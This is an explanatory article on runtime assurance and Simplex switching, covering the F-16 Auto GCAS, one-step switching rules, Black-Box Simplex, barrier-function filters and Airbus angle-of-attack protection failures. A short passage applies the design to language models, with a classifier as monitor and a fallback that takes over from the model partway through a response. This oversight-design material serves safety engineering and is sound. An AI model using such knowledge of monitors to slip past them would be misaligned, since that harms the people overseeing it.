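# Runtime assurance switching for language models: can a simple trusted fallback take over from a complex model?

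## What is runtime assurance, and what is the Simplex architecture?

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a system safe when nobody has proved that its controller will always act safely. The controller may be a person, a complicated program or a neural network. A separate component monitors the system during operation and overrides the controller when the system is about to become unsafe. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of the method, a switch transfers control from the complex controller to a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly. Engineers use runtime assurance in aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and robot arms.

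### The F-16 recovery of May 2016

The US Air Force flies a working example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how it recovered an F-16 fighter over the Arizona desert on May 5, 2016, after the student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude and then commanded a pull-up, while the instructor, from his own aircraft, shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. At about the third shout, Auto GCAS took the controls, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

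The student later described waking to the word "recover" and seeing the ground approach very fast. According to Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student immediately began to pull up, but the automatic maneuver had already started. He therefore contributed only to the end of the recovery.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile that it builds from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it has cleared the ground. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to act, takes over only if the pilot does nothing, and gives control back once the aircraft is on a safe path.

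Needless interventions were a central worry for the designers, because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. Amy Burns, a program manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gave Shapiro the system's three requirements in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which rules out maneuvers beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low-level flight, weapons delivery or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. Collision prevention ranks below the other two because a false positive, a takeover triggered by something safe, could itself cause an accident. For example, an aircraft might pull up abruptly in the middle of a formation. Auto GCAS therefore acts at the last instant at which the maneuver still works, when few pilots in control of their aircraft would still be heading for the ground, and the pilot can override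 it.

Waiting that long requires a maneuver that works nearly every time. According to Shapiro, AFRL's development and testing, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that the US Navy also used 64 flights to test a related system for its older F/A-18 Hornets. Sixteen of those flights, over flat desert and mountains, were used to check that the system would not issue false warnings or take over without cause.

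Sources disagree slightly on how many aircraft Auto GCAS has saved. The latest dated Air Force count, from 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s, as reported second-hand in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). AFRL's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. On December 2, 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures, so the 2026 figures may not come from a new count. These counts show that Auto GCAS saves lives but not how often it errs, because they leave out needless takeovers and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

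### Primary controller, monitor, switch and fallback

Auto GCAS has the same parts as any Simplex design. The pilot is the primary controller, the capable but unverified component that normally has control. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain to check whether the primary controller may keep control. If it may not, a switching rule hands control to the fallback, which rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Returning control to the pilot afterwards is called reverse switching.

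Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance more generally as a filter on commands. The primary controller issues a desired command. The assurance mechanism takes that command and the current state of the system, such as its position and speed, and outputs an actual command, which must be safe and should otherwise stay as close as possible to the desired one. A Simplex switch either passes the primary controller's command through unchanged or replaces it with the fallback's command. Some other designs correct the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, without handing control to a fallback.

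The main attraction of runtime assurance is that the safety proof does not depend on how the primary controller works inside. Engineers can retrain or replace the primary controller without repeating the proof, and the proof does not get harder as the controller grows more complex. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance is meant to increase confidence in a system, and that its builders still need some confidence in the primary controller.

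Safety depends on the parts other than the untrusted controller. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a paper on drones by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, gives two conditions for using an untrusted controller safely. The monitor must detect improper behavior early enough for the fallback to correct it, and the fallback itself must be trustworthy. The switch must be trustworthy too, since a correct alarm is useless if the fallback doesn't get control. The same is true of the sensors and the mathematical model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system deviates significantly from that model. For Auto GCAS, the jet's satellite-derived position, the stored terrain and the estimate of what the jet can do all have to be right.

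"Trusted" is a high standard here. Commercial aviation rules call a failure "extremely improbable" only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can test a neural network for a billion flight hours to check that it meets this standard. A short program with one job is easier to prove correct than a long one, and the Simplex architecture relies on this difference.

### Sha's argument for simplicity

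Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. One early purpose was to let engineers upgrade control software safely while the system was running. Sha gave the general argument in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains the idea as a division of labor. Many control tasks have a minimum that the system must achieve and a longer list of features that users would like. An algorithm that achieves only the minimum can be simple enough to verify, but one that provides the full list usually is not. Simplex combines the two so that the system keeps the safety of the simple algorithm and gains the features of the complex one.

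*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture adapted from Sha's slides, uses power steering as an example. Drivers want steering to be easy but need it to work, so a mechanical linkage remains in case the power fails. Sha's well-known example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which are simpler and had been in service for decades.

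The lecture also gives the argument a mathematical form, starting from three observations about software. Complexity breeds bugs. The last few bugs in a program take far more effort to find than the first ones. And every project has a finite budget. A simple formula that fits them is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity does the same damage as halving the effort.

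A component that fails on average once in ten years has about a 90 percent chance of lasting one year without failing. Majority voting among three versions written by different teams is a common way to improve reliability, but with a fixed total budget it lowers that chance to about 83 percent. Each version gets a third of the effort and fails three times as often, and at least two of the three must last the year. If the project instead splits the same budget equally between the complex component and a backup one-tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of them lasts the year is above 99 percent. The difference is larger over 15 years, when the chance is about 22 percent for the single component and about 75 percent for the pair.

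These figures somewhat overstate the design's reliability. They count the system as working whenever either part works, and they are accurate only if the two parts fail independently and the switch detects every failure in time. They also count the backup's success as equal to the original's, although the backup provides only the minimum needed for safety. Still, the comparison explains why Sha preferred one simple backup to several complex ones.

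Crenshaw tried the idea on a laboratory testbed of small cars steered with the help of a camera. In 2004 the cars sometimes collided because the vision software got their positions wrong. With a Simplex design in the vision software, the testbed reported cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time in trials. It also stopped any car whose position was uncertain, a very simple fallback that is enough for a toy car on a floor.

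### Adoption in aviation

Aviation bodies have since included the pattern in their guidance. The standards organization ASTM International publishes F3269, a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behavior of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. NASA has also issued guidance. Slagel and colleagues link this interest to aircraft builders' wish to use neural networks that they cannot verify by the usual means. Runtime assurance could let them use such a network by monitoring it and keeping a trusted controller ready to take over.

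NASA's *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) describes Simplex in a mathematical language that covers both the steps of a program and the continuous motion of a vehicle. The researchers wrote the framework in a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, and illustrated it with an automatic braking system. In the drone paper, they applied it to a drone following another, a drone dodging oncoming traffic and an aircraft that has to stay inside its permitted airspace. Throughout, they treated the untrusted controller as a black box and made only a few assumptions, such as a maximum speed. For the drone following another, attempting the proof revealed a limit on how much time may pass between two checks by the monitor. The researchers did not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system.

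### Safe at this moment and safe from now on

Runtime assurance relies on a distinction between two sets of states, because a monitor that reacts only after a rule is broken is too late to prevent the violation.

The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. For an F-16 and the rule "do not hit the ground", that means every state in which the jet is still in the air. The recovery region is smaller and contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from now on. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recovery region because no brakes could stop it in two feet. A monitor that raises the alarm at this point is too late to prevent the crash.

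The recovery region depends on the fallback as well as on the danger. Better brakes, for example, enlarge it. A jet in a steeper or faster dive needs more height to pull up, so the edge of its recovery region is higher. Slagel and colleagues define a recoverable state more strictly, requiring that the fallback also be able to return control eventually. Under either definition, the switch must act while the system is still inside the region, and the designer has to know where the edge is.

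### From vehicles to text

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. A runtime monitor checks the learned controller, and a verified safe controller is ready to take over. That fallback still acts on a physical machine, while a switch for a chatbot would have to work with text.

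A large language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short unit of text, often a word, sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the token prefix, which is everything it has read and written so far, including the user's request, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks the next token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random with likelier tokens drawn more often, so the same request can lead to different responses. The software adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end. A response of a few hundred words takes hundreds of steps.

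Chat services commonly stream their responses, sending text to the user's screen while the model is still writing. Released text is text that has reached the user or another program, and nobody can take it back. A service can hold recent text in a buffer so that software can check or delete it before release, but the user then waits longer for each word.

The obvious way to apply this design to a language model is to treat the model as the primary controller and a classifier, a program trained to recognize harmful text, as the monitor. The fallback is a fixed refusal, or a weaker model that its developers trust more. In the F-16, the monitor compares the flight path with a map, and the fallback is a pull-up that engineers had tested more than a thousand times. The question is whether a simple trusted fallback can take over from a language model partway through a response, and how much of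 the assurance that pilots get from this design would carry over.

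## How does the switch decide when to take control and when to give it back?

A machine keeps moving between checks, so the switch must act slightly before the machine reaches the edge of the recovery region. The farther the machine could move before the next check, the earlier the switch must act.

### The one-step rule

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance is a property of the system and its controller together. For example, one driver might keep a car clear of a nearby wall while another hits it. The recovery region is forward invariant under the fallback, which always leads from one recoverable state to another, but usually not under the primary controller.

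The one-step rule closes this gap. Before the primary controller's command takes effect, the monitor works out every state that the system could be in at the next check if the command were carried out. If all of those states lie in the recovery region, the switch lets the command through. If even one lies outside, the switch uses the fallback's command instead. The next state is in the recovery region in both cases, so the same reasoning applies at every later check. A system that starts in the recovery region therefore stays in it, whatever the primary controller commands.

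Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can accelerate at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The fallback is full braking, which slows the car at 5 m/s². A car with speed v and braking deceleration B needs v²/(2B) to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 m, so at this speed the recovery region ends 40 m from the wall.

The switch has to act a little earlier than that. In the worst case, the monitor approves a command and the car accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. It covers 2.01 m in that time and reaches 20.2 m/s, from which it needs another 40.8 m to stop. With A for the acceleration and T for the time between checks, the required distance is

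vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≈ 42.8 m

Once the wall is nearer than this, the switch must not let the car accelerate. If the monitor can read the command, it does not have to assume full throttle. For a car that is only coasting, 42 m is enough.

The formula is used in practice. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes software that derives such conditions automatically. Its opening example is a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track section, and the software produces exactly this expression as the condition for letting the train accelerate. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, arrived at the same expression for cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines a safe following distance as the distance the rear car travels if it accelerates during its response time and then brakes,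 minus the distance the front car needs to stop, which is zero if the front car is standing still.

Small mistakes in the rule have large effects. If the monitor ignores the time between checks and switches only when the wall is within 40 m, it might approve full throttle at 40.1 m. The car would then hit the wall at about 5 m/s despite full braking from the next check on. A monitor that tests only for contact does far worse. Even if it predicted whether the car would touch the wall before the next check, it would switch only about 2 m from the wall. Braking over that distance lowers the impact speed from 20 m/s to 19.5 m/s.

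The switch also has to act earlier when checks are less frequent. With one check per second instead of ten, the switch in this example would have to act at 69.4 m. Slagel and colleagues found the same effect in their braking example, where the switching condition has to cover the case in which the monitor takes a reading just before the car crosses the limit and the next one only after the longest permitted delay.

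### Computing the recovery region in advance or online

For the car, a single formula describes the recovery region, and the monitor only has to put in the current speed and distance. Hobbs and colleagues call this explicit monitoring. Engineers compute the region before the system runs, and the check is fast. The region is hard to find for anything more complicated than a car on a straight road. The usual methods scale poorly with the number of variables, and they often yield a region much smaller than the true one. The system is still safe, but the switch often takes control earlier than necessary.

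Implicit monitoring checks individual states instead of computing the whole recoverable region. The monitor takes the state that the primary controller's command would lead to and simulates the fallback from there. If the simulated path breaks no safety rule and ends somewhere known to be safe indefinitely, the state is recoverable. The safe ending is needed because the simulation covers a limited time, and a path that is safe for ten seconds might lead to a crash in the eleventh. For a car, the safe ending is a standstill; for an airplane, a holding circle; and for a spacecraft, an orbit that stays clear of other objects. Auto GCAS uses implicit monitoring.

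Simulation adapts more easily to a changing environment because engineers only need to update the model, not recompute a region. However, its forecasts are less accurate over longer simulated paths, and the computer must finish them in time. Designers can combine the two methods by computing a modest safe set in advance and simulating only as far as that set. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) did something similar for a pendulum balanced upright in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*. Combining advance and online computation gave them a usable region 227 percent larger than an earlier method's.

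Knowing the edge of the region also helps designers keep the switch from taking over too early. Auto GCAS's designers measured the time left before a pull-up would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds left would not bother an alert pilot. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

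### Black-Box Simplex

A classic Simplex design needs a fallback that engineers have verified, and for a complicated system this can be very hard to produce. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) In their design, the fallback proposes whole plans, and the monitor checks each plan while the system is running. The monitor always keeps one plan in storage that has passed the check. Each cycle has five steps:

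1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback builds a candidate plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the primary controller's command.
3. The monitor checks the candidate. If it passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, the stored plan stays.
4. The switch carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the switch keeps it and repeats it in every later cycle until a new plan passes.
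5. The system moves to its next state.

A candidate plan passes only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system will never break a safety rule if it follows the plan and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances occur within assumed limits.

In the braking example, the candidate plan is "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill". At 50 m from the wall, the plan passes and the car accelerates. At 42.5 m and 20 m/s, the plan fails because the car would need 42.8 m to complete it. The switch then carries out the rest of the previous plan, which is to brake. For this simple system, Black-Box Simplex gives the same result as the one-step rule.

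The system never breaks a safety rule if it starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. This result, the safety theorem, holds whatever the primary controller and the fallback output. The proof is by induction on the cycles. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start by assumption. Suppose it is permanently safe at the beginning of some cycle. The monitor either keeps it or replaces it with another plan that is permanently safe from the same state, so the switch acts on a permanently safe plan. The first command of that plan therefore leads to an allowed state, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there, since otherwise the whole plan would not have been. The next cycle therefore also begins with a permanently safe plan, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

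A monitor that rejected every candidate would satisfy the safety theorem but be useless, because the system would follow its first plan forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on what they call transparency, which gives three conditions under which the system carries out the primary controller's command in every cycle. Each command must leave the system in a state from which some permanently safe plan exists. The fallback must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every permanently safe plan. The safety theorem assumes nothing about either controller, so a poor controller can reduce performance without making the system unsafe.

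In one of two simulations of the design, robots started on a circle and had to swap sides without colliding. Both controllers planned by numerical optimization, which the researchers cut short to make the controllers unreliable. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan at the eleventh step in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and all seven robots followed the stored plan to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans. Every robot still reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7.

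In the other simulation, groups of F-16s flew toward the center of a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of that system has covered encounters between two aircraft. In a group of three using the networks alone, two aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a group of fifteen, the networks alone failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout without being programmed to do so.

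Four aircraft stayed safe both with the networks alone and with Black-Box Simplex. The networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex kept them only 1,600 feet apart and changed their direct routes much less.

These results show that two unreliable controllers can form a safe system, at least when the monitor's forecasts are right. The monitor forecast the F-16s' flight with the same kind of model that the simulation used, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of errors in the model. Forecasting may also be too slow. On the researchers' laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Forecasting one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft one after another would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the system had to choose a command every two seconds. A late check is not dangerous in this design, because the system follows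 the stored plan until a new one passes. But if checks are often late, the primary controller will seldom control the aircraft.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex architecture, a primary controller that had been switched out stayed off until a person turned it on again. Returning control automatically, called reverse switching, is more useful, but doing so as soon as the alarm stops works badly.

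The car example shows why. Suppose the switch applies the brakes exactly at the limit of 42.8 m. After a tenth of a second, the car has slowed to 19.5 m/s and has about 7 cm more room than the switch requires to allow acceleration at that speed. The alarm stops, the primary controller regains control and accelerates, and the alarm returns at the next check. The car never becomes unsafe, but the brakes go on, off and on again within three checks, which engineers call chatter. According to Hobbs and colleagues, chatter can wear out moving parts and makes the ride unpleasant.

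The remedy is a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) propose two general rules in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Under the first, the monitor simulates the primary controller for some number of steps and returns control only if the monitor would not have to take over again in that time. Under the second, the system must be a certain distance from the switching boundary. They used this second rule for a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles. At the rover's top speed, the primary controller loses control when the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It regains control only when nothing is within 0.81 m.

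The return rule does not affect safety as long as it never permits a command that the one-step rule would forbid, but it may affect whether control returns at all. To prove that control returns, Slagel and colleagues need a return condition that the fallback can reach and that stays true once reached.

Returning control also makes little sense if the primary controller will repeat its mistake. In Neural Simplex, the primary controller is a neural network that keeps training while the fallback is in charge. At each step, the network proposes a command, and software simulates its effect instead of carrying it out. The network then gets a reward, or a large penalty if the command would have left the recovery region. The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback had to take over in 456 of these runs, which yielded about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested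 the network without any fallback from 1,000 starting positions. After the extra training, the number of runs with an unrecoverable move fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the field. The network still needed its fallback because of the 8 remaining unrecoverable moves.

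The same study includes an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only turn the pump off, because no controller can remove insulin already in the body. The switch must therefore act before the harmful dose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the initial network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none.

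The network's safety depends on which commands it learns from. In a further test with a balancing pendulum, the researchers replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the network only on the replacements. The resulting controllers, whose training included no examples of what to avoid, failed in all 1,000 test runs, whereas controllers penalized for their own bad commands never failed. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), which presents a successor design, nevertheless favors learning from the fallback's commands during a takeover because this requires no simulation.

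### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

With a Simplex switch, the primary controller drives the car until it is 42.8 m from the wall, and then the car brakes with full force. A barrier-function filter intervenes earlier and more gently.

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state. It is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside, and the filter limits how fast it may fall. For a system that a monitor checks in steps, the condition is

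h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.1, h may lose at most a tenth of its value per step. After k steps it is still at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, which is never negative, so the system never leaves the safe set. Among all commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's command. Researchers have since applied the same idea to text generation.

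For the car, a natural choice of h is the room left over after full braking, which is the distance to the wall minus v²/2B. At 20 m/s and with γ = 0.1, the filter gives these limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | 2 m/s² (full throttle) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (coasting) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

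With γ = 1, the condition requires only that h not be negative at the next check. This is the same as the one-step rule, so the car may use full throttle until the wall is 42.8 m away. A smaller γ makes the ride smoother but interferes with the primary controller sooner.

The filter works only if every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition. The car always has one, since full braking leaves h unchanged. For most systems, finding an h with this property is hard, and is essentially the same problem as computing the recovery region in advance. Backup barrier functions avoid this problem by simulating a fallback, as implicit monitoring does. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) point out that this takes a lot of computation. For a system with n variables, the computer must solve n + n² differential equations at every step,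 which comes to 272 for an aircraft model with 16 variables.

A method that needs less computation mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the fallback more weight near the edge of the safe set. In a simulation by van Wijk and colleagues, a mixture with a hand-chosen weighting began to oscillate near that edge because the two controllers were working against each other. The researchers derived a formula for the smallest weight the fallback needs at each moment. In the same simulation, the formula removed the oscillation and matched the result of the method that needs more computation.

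### What the guarantees assume

All of these designs come with proofs, and the proofs rest on five assumptions:

- The model is accurate. If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, and a switch at 42.8 m leaves it hitting the wall at about 7.6 m/s. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes monitors that also compare the system's actual motion with the model. They help only in part. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, a switch can replace a bad command before it takes effect, but an error in the model shows up only in its physical consequences. The model also includes assumptions about others on the road. At 20 m/s, Mobileye's formula gives the car in the example a following distance of 17.8 m if the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and 22.8 m if it can reach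 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because assuming the worst about everyone would bring traffic to a halt.
- The monitor knows the state. If the speedometer shows 20 m/s when the car is doing 21 m/s, the switch acts more than 4 m too late. A monitor can allow for known measurement errors by checking every state that fits its readings. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots in about 1.5 milliseconds, but the greater the uncertainty, the earlier the switch must act.
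- There is enough time. The monitor has to finish its check before the next command is due. A controller may also fail to answer at all, for example because it is stuck in a loop, so the switch needs a time limit and a default command.
- The fallback works when the switch calls on it. Black-Box Simplex does without a verified fallback, but it still needs a safe plan to start from and brakes or control surfaces that respond. Auto GCAS monitors the equipment it depends on and does not start a recovery if some of it has failed, since a faulty attitude sensor could make it roll the jet upside down and pull toward the ground.
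- There is no route around the switch. Every command from the primary controller has to pass through it. An unverified controller can also do harm without sending a command, for instance by crashing a computer that it shares with the monitor. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware for this reason.

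## How has automatic takeover failed in aircraft and rockets?

Several of the best-documented failures of automatic protection in flight began with a wrong reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air no longer follows the wing, and the aircraft loses much of its lift and stalls. Lowering the nose corrects the stall.

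The flight computers on modern Airbus airliners carry out the pilot's commands and also check the angle of attack. If it passes a threshold, the computers automatically lower the nose, even when the pilot is pulling back on the sidestick. This is runtime assurance in the broad sense of a filter on commands. The pilot or autopilot is the primary controller, the threshold check is the monitor, and the automatic nose-down command is the fallback. Airbus calls each set of rules that the computers can apply a control law. Normal law includes all the protections. If the computers detect certain faults, they switch to alternate law, which has fewer protections and leaves more to the pilots.

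### Qantas Flight 72: false data from one unit

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth in clear weather, with 315 people on board. The Airbus A330 had three air data units, each of which sent the flight computers its own measurements of speed, altitude and angle of attack. One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, among the correct ones. The autopilot disconnected, and two minutes later the nose dropped. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the plane did not respond for about 1.8 seconds. It fell 690 feet in 23 seconds, and nearly everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first.

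The aircraft had been nowhere near a stall. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced both dives to the way the flight computers filtered out bad readings, as the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains. For most measurements, the computers used the middle one of the three values, so a single bad unit could not affect the result. They treated angle of attack differently because of where the sensors are. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same direction, and the middle value would then be wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with three rules to keep a faulty sensor from distorting it:

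- If any sensor differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over one second, the computers rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 jumped away from the middle value, the computers stopped using both and kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next readings from sensors 1 and 2 without checking them against sensor 3.

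Under these rules, single spikes and most series of spikes did no harm. The rules failed when a short spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended. On Flight 72, the faulty unit reported 50.6 degrees at that moment. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees, and the computers used the average, about 26 degrees. Two protections responded and together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, close to the most they could command. A larger error would have done less harm, because if the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to alternate law, which lacks one of the two protections.

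Each computer also checked its own calculations, using two channels that computed every command separately and ran software written by different teams. But both teams had worked from the same specification, and both channels commanded the dive. Their outputs differed only briefly, because they sampled the sensors at slightly different times, but this was enough to make the system transfer control of the elevators to another computer. The replacement used the same algorithm, and it commanded the second dive when the spikes again came at the wrong moments.

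Airbus had introduced the flaw while fixing another fault. Flight tests before certification had shown a problem in the original algorithm, and engineers replaced it in 1991 and 1992. Their safety assessment listed a dive caused by a falsely high angle of attack as a hazard, but they did not identify this way it could happen. Airbus told the ATSB that it had assumed the algorithm could cope with any problem in a single unit. The investigators found that Airbus had followed the industry standards of the time. They also thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through all types of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes.

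Eight days after the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit with this kind of fault. On December 27, 2008, the fault occurred on another A330 flown by the same airline. The crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm to remove the 1.2-second wait and reject a unit whose readings keep jumping.

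### Frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829 and XL Airways 888T

Three sensors offer little protection if the same conditions disable two of them. On November 5, 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321, was climbing from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. Both stayed at about 4.5 degrees for an hour and a half, according to the interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015).

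The threshold for the protection depends on speed, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when the aircraft flies faster. As the jet accelerated, the threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, just below the frozen reading. With the autopilot on, the protection would not have activated until the threshold was exceeded by another degree. The co-pilot, who had noticed something odd on the speed display, switched the autopilot off, and the computers lowered the nose. He pulled the sidestick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the jet was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the sidestick all the way back and leveled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below the starting height.

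The third sensor was working, but the computers did not use it while the other two were available. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the third sensor's unit altogether because its correct reading differed too much from the frozen ones.

The captain then had to hold the sidestick more than halfway back for nearly an hour to keep the jet level. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. The crew switched off the healthy unit, which changed nothing, and switched it on again. The technicians looked at the three readings and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers changed to alternate law and the protection stopped. The jet again flew level without constant pulling on the sidestick and landed safely.

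*Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), an order from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a worse possible outcome, in which even pulling the sidestick fully back cannot stop the dive. The aircraft gains speed as it descends, the higher speed lowers the threshold further, and the computers keep pitching the nose down.

The design relied on two agreeing sensors being right. According to the ATSB, Airbus had classed it as "extremely improbable" that two units on the A330 or the similar A340 would fail in the same way at the same time. That estimate makes sense for faults that strike each unit at random, but ice can affect all the sensors on an aircraft during the same climb. *US FAA and EASA issue Emergency Airworthiness Directive on Airbus A320 family* (2012) reproduces a directive about an A330 on which, two years before the Lufthansa flight, ice or something similar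 blocked all the sensors during a climb. The protection then activated as the aircraft sped up. In 2013, EASA ordered airlines to replace a type of sensor mounting plate on the A320 family, which includes the A321. This dealt with one source of blockage, but the Lufthansa sensors still froze.

After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus and EASA gave crews an emergency procedure for overruling the protection. Crews switch off two of the three air data units, which forces the computers into alternate law. EASA later ordered airlines to replace the sensors most vulnerable to bad weather. Airlines may now remove the procedure from the flight manual if an aircraft has suitable sensors and a newer version of the flight control computer.

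Six years earlier, the same fault had the opposite effect. On November 27, 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased Airbus A320 to Air New Zealand, and seven people were on board for a flight to check its systems. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered the sensors three days earlier, when workers rinsed the aircraft. The water froze at about 32,000 feet, and two of the three sensors stopped moving without the crew knowing.

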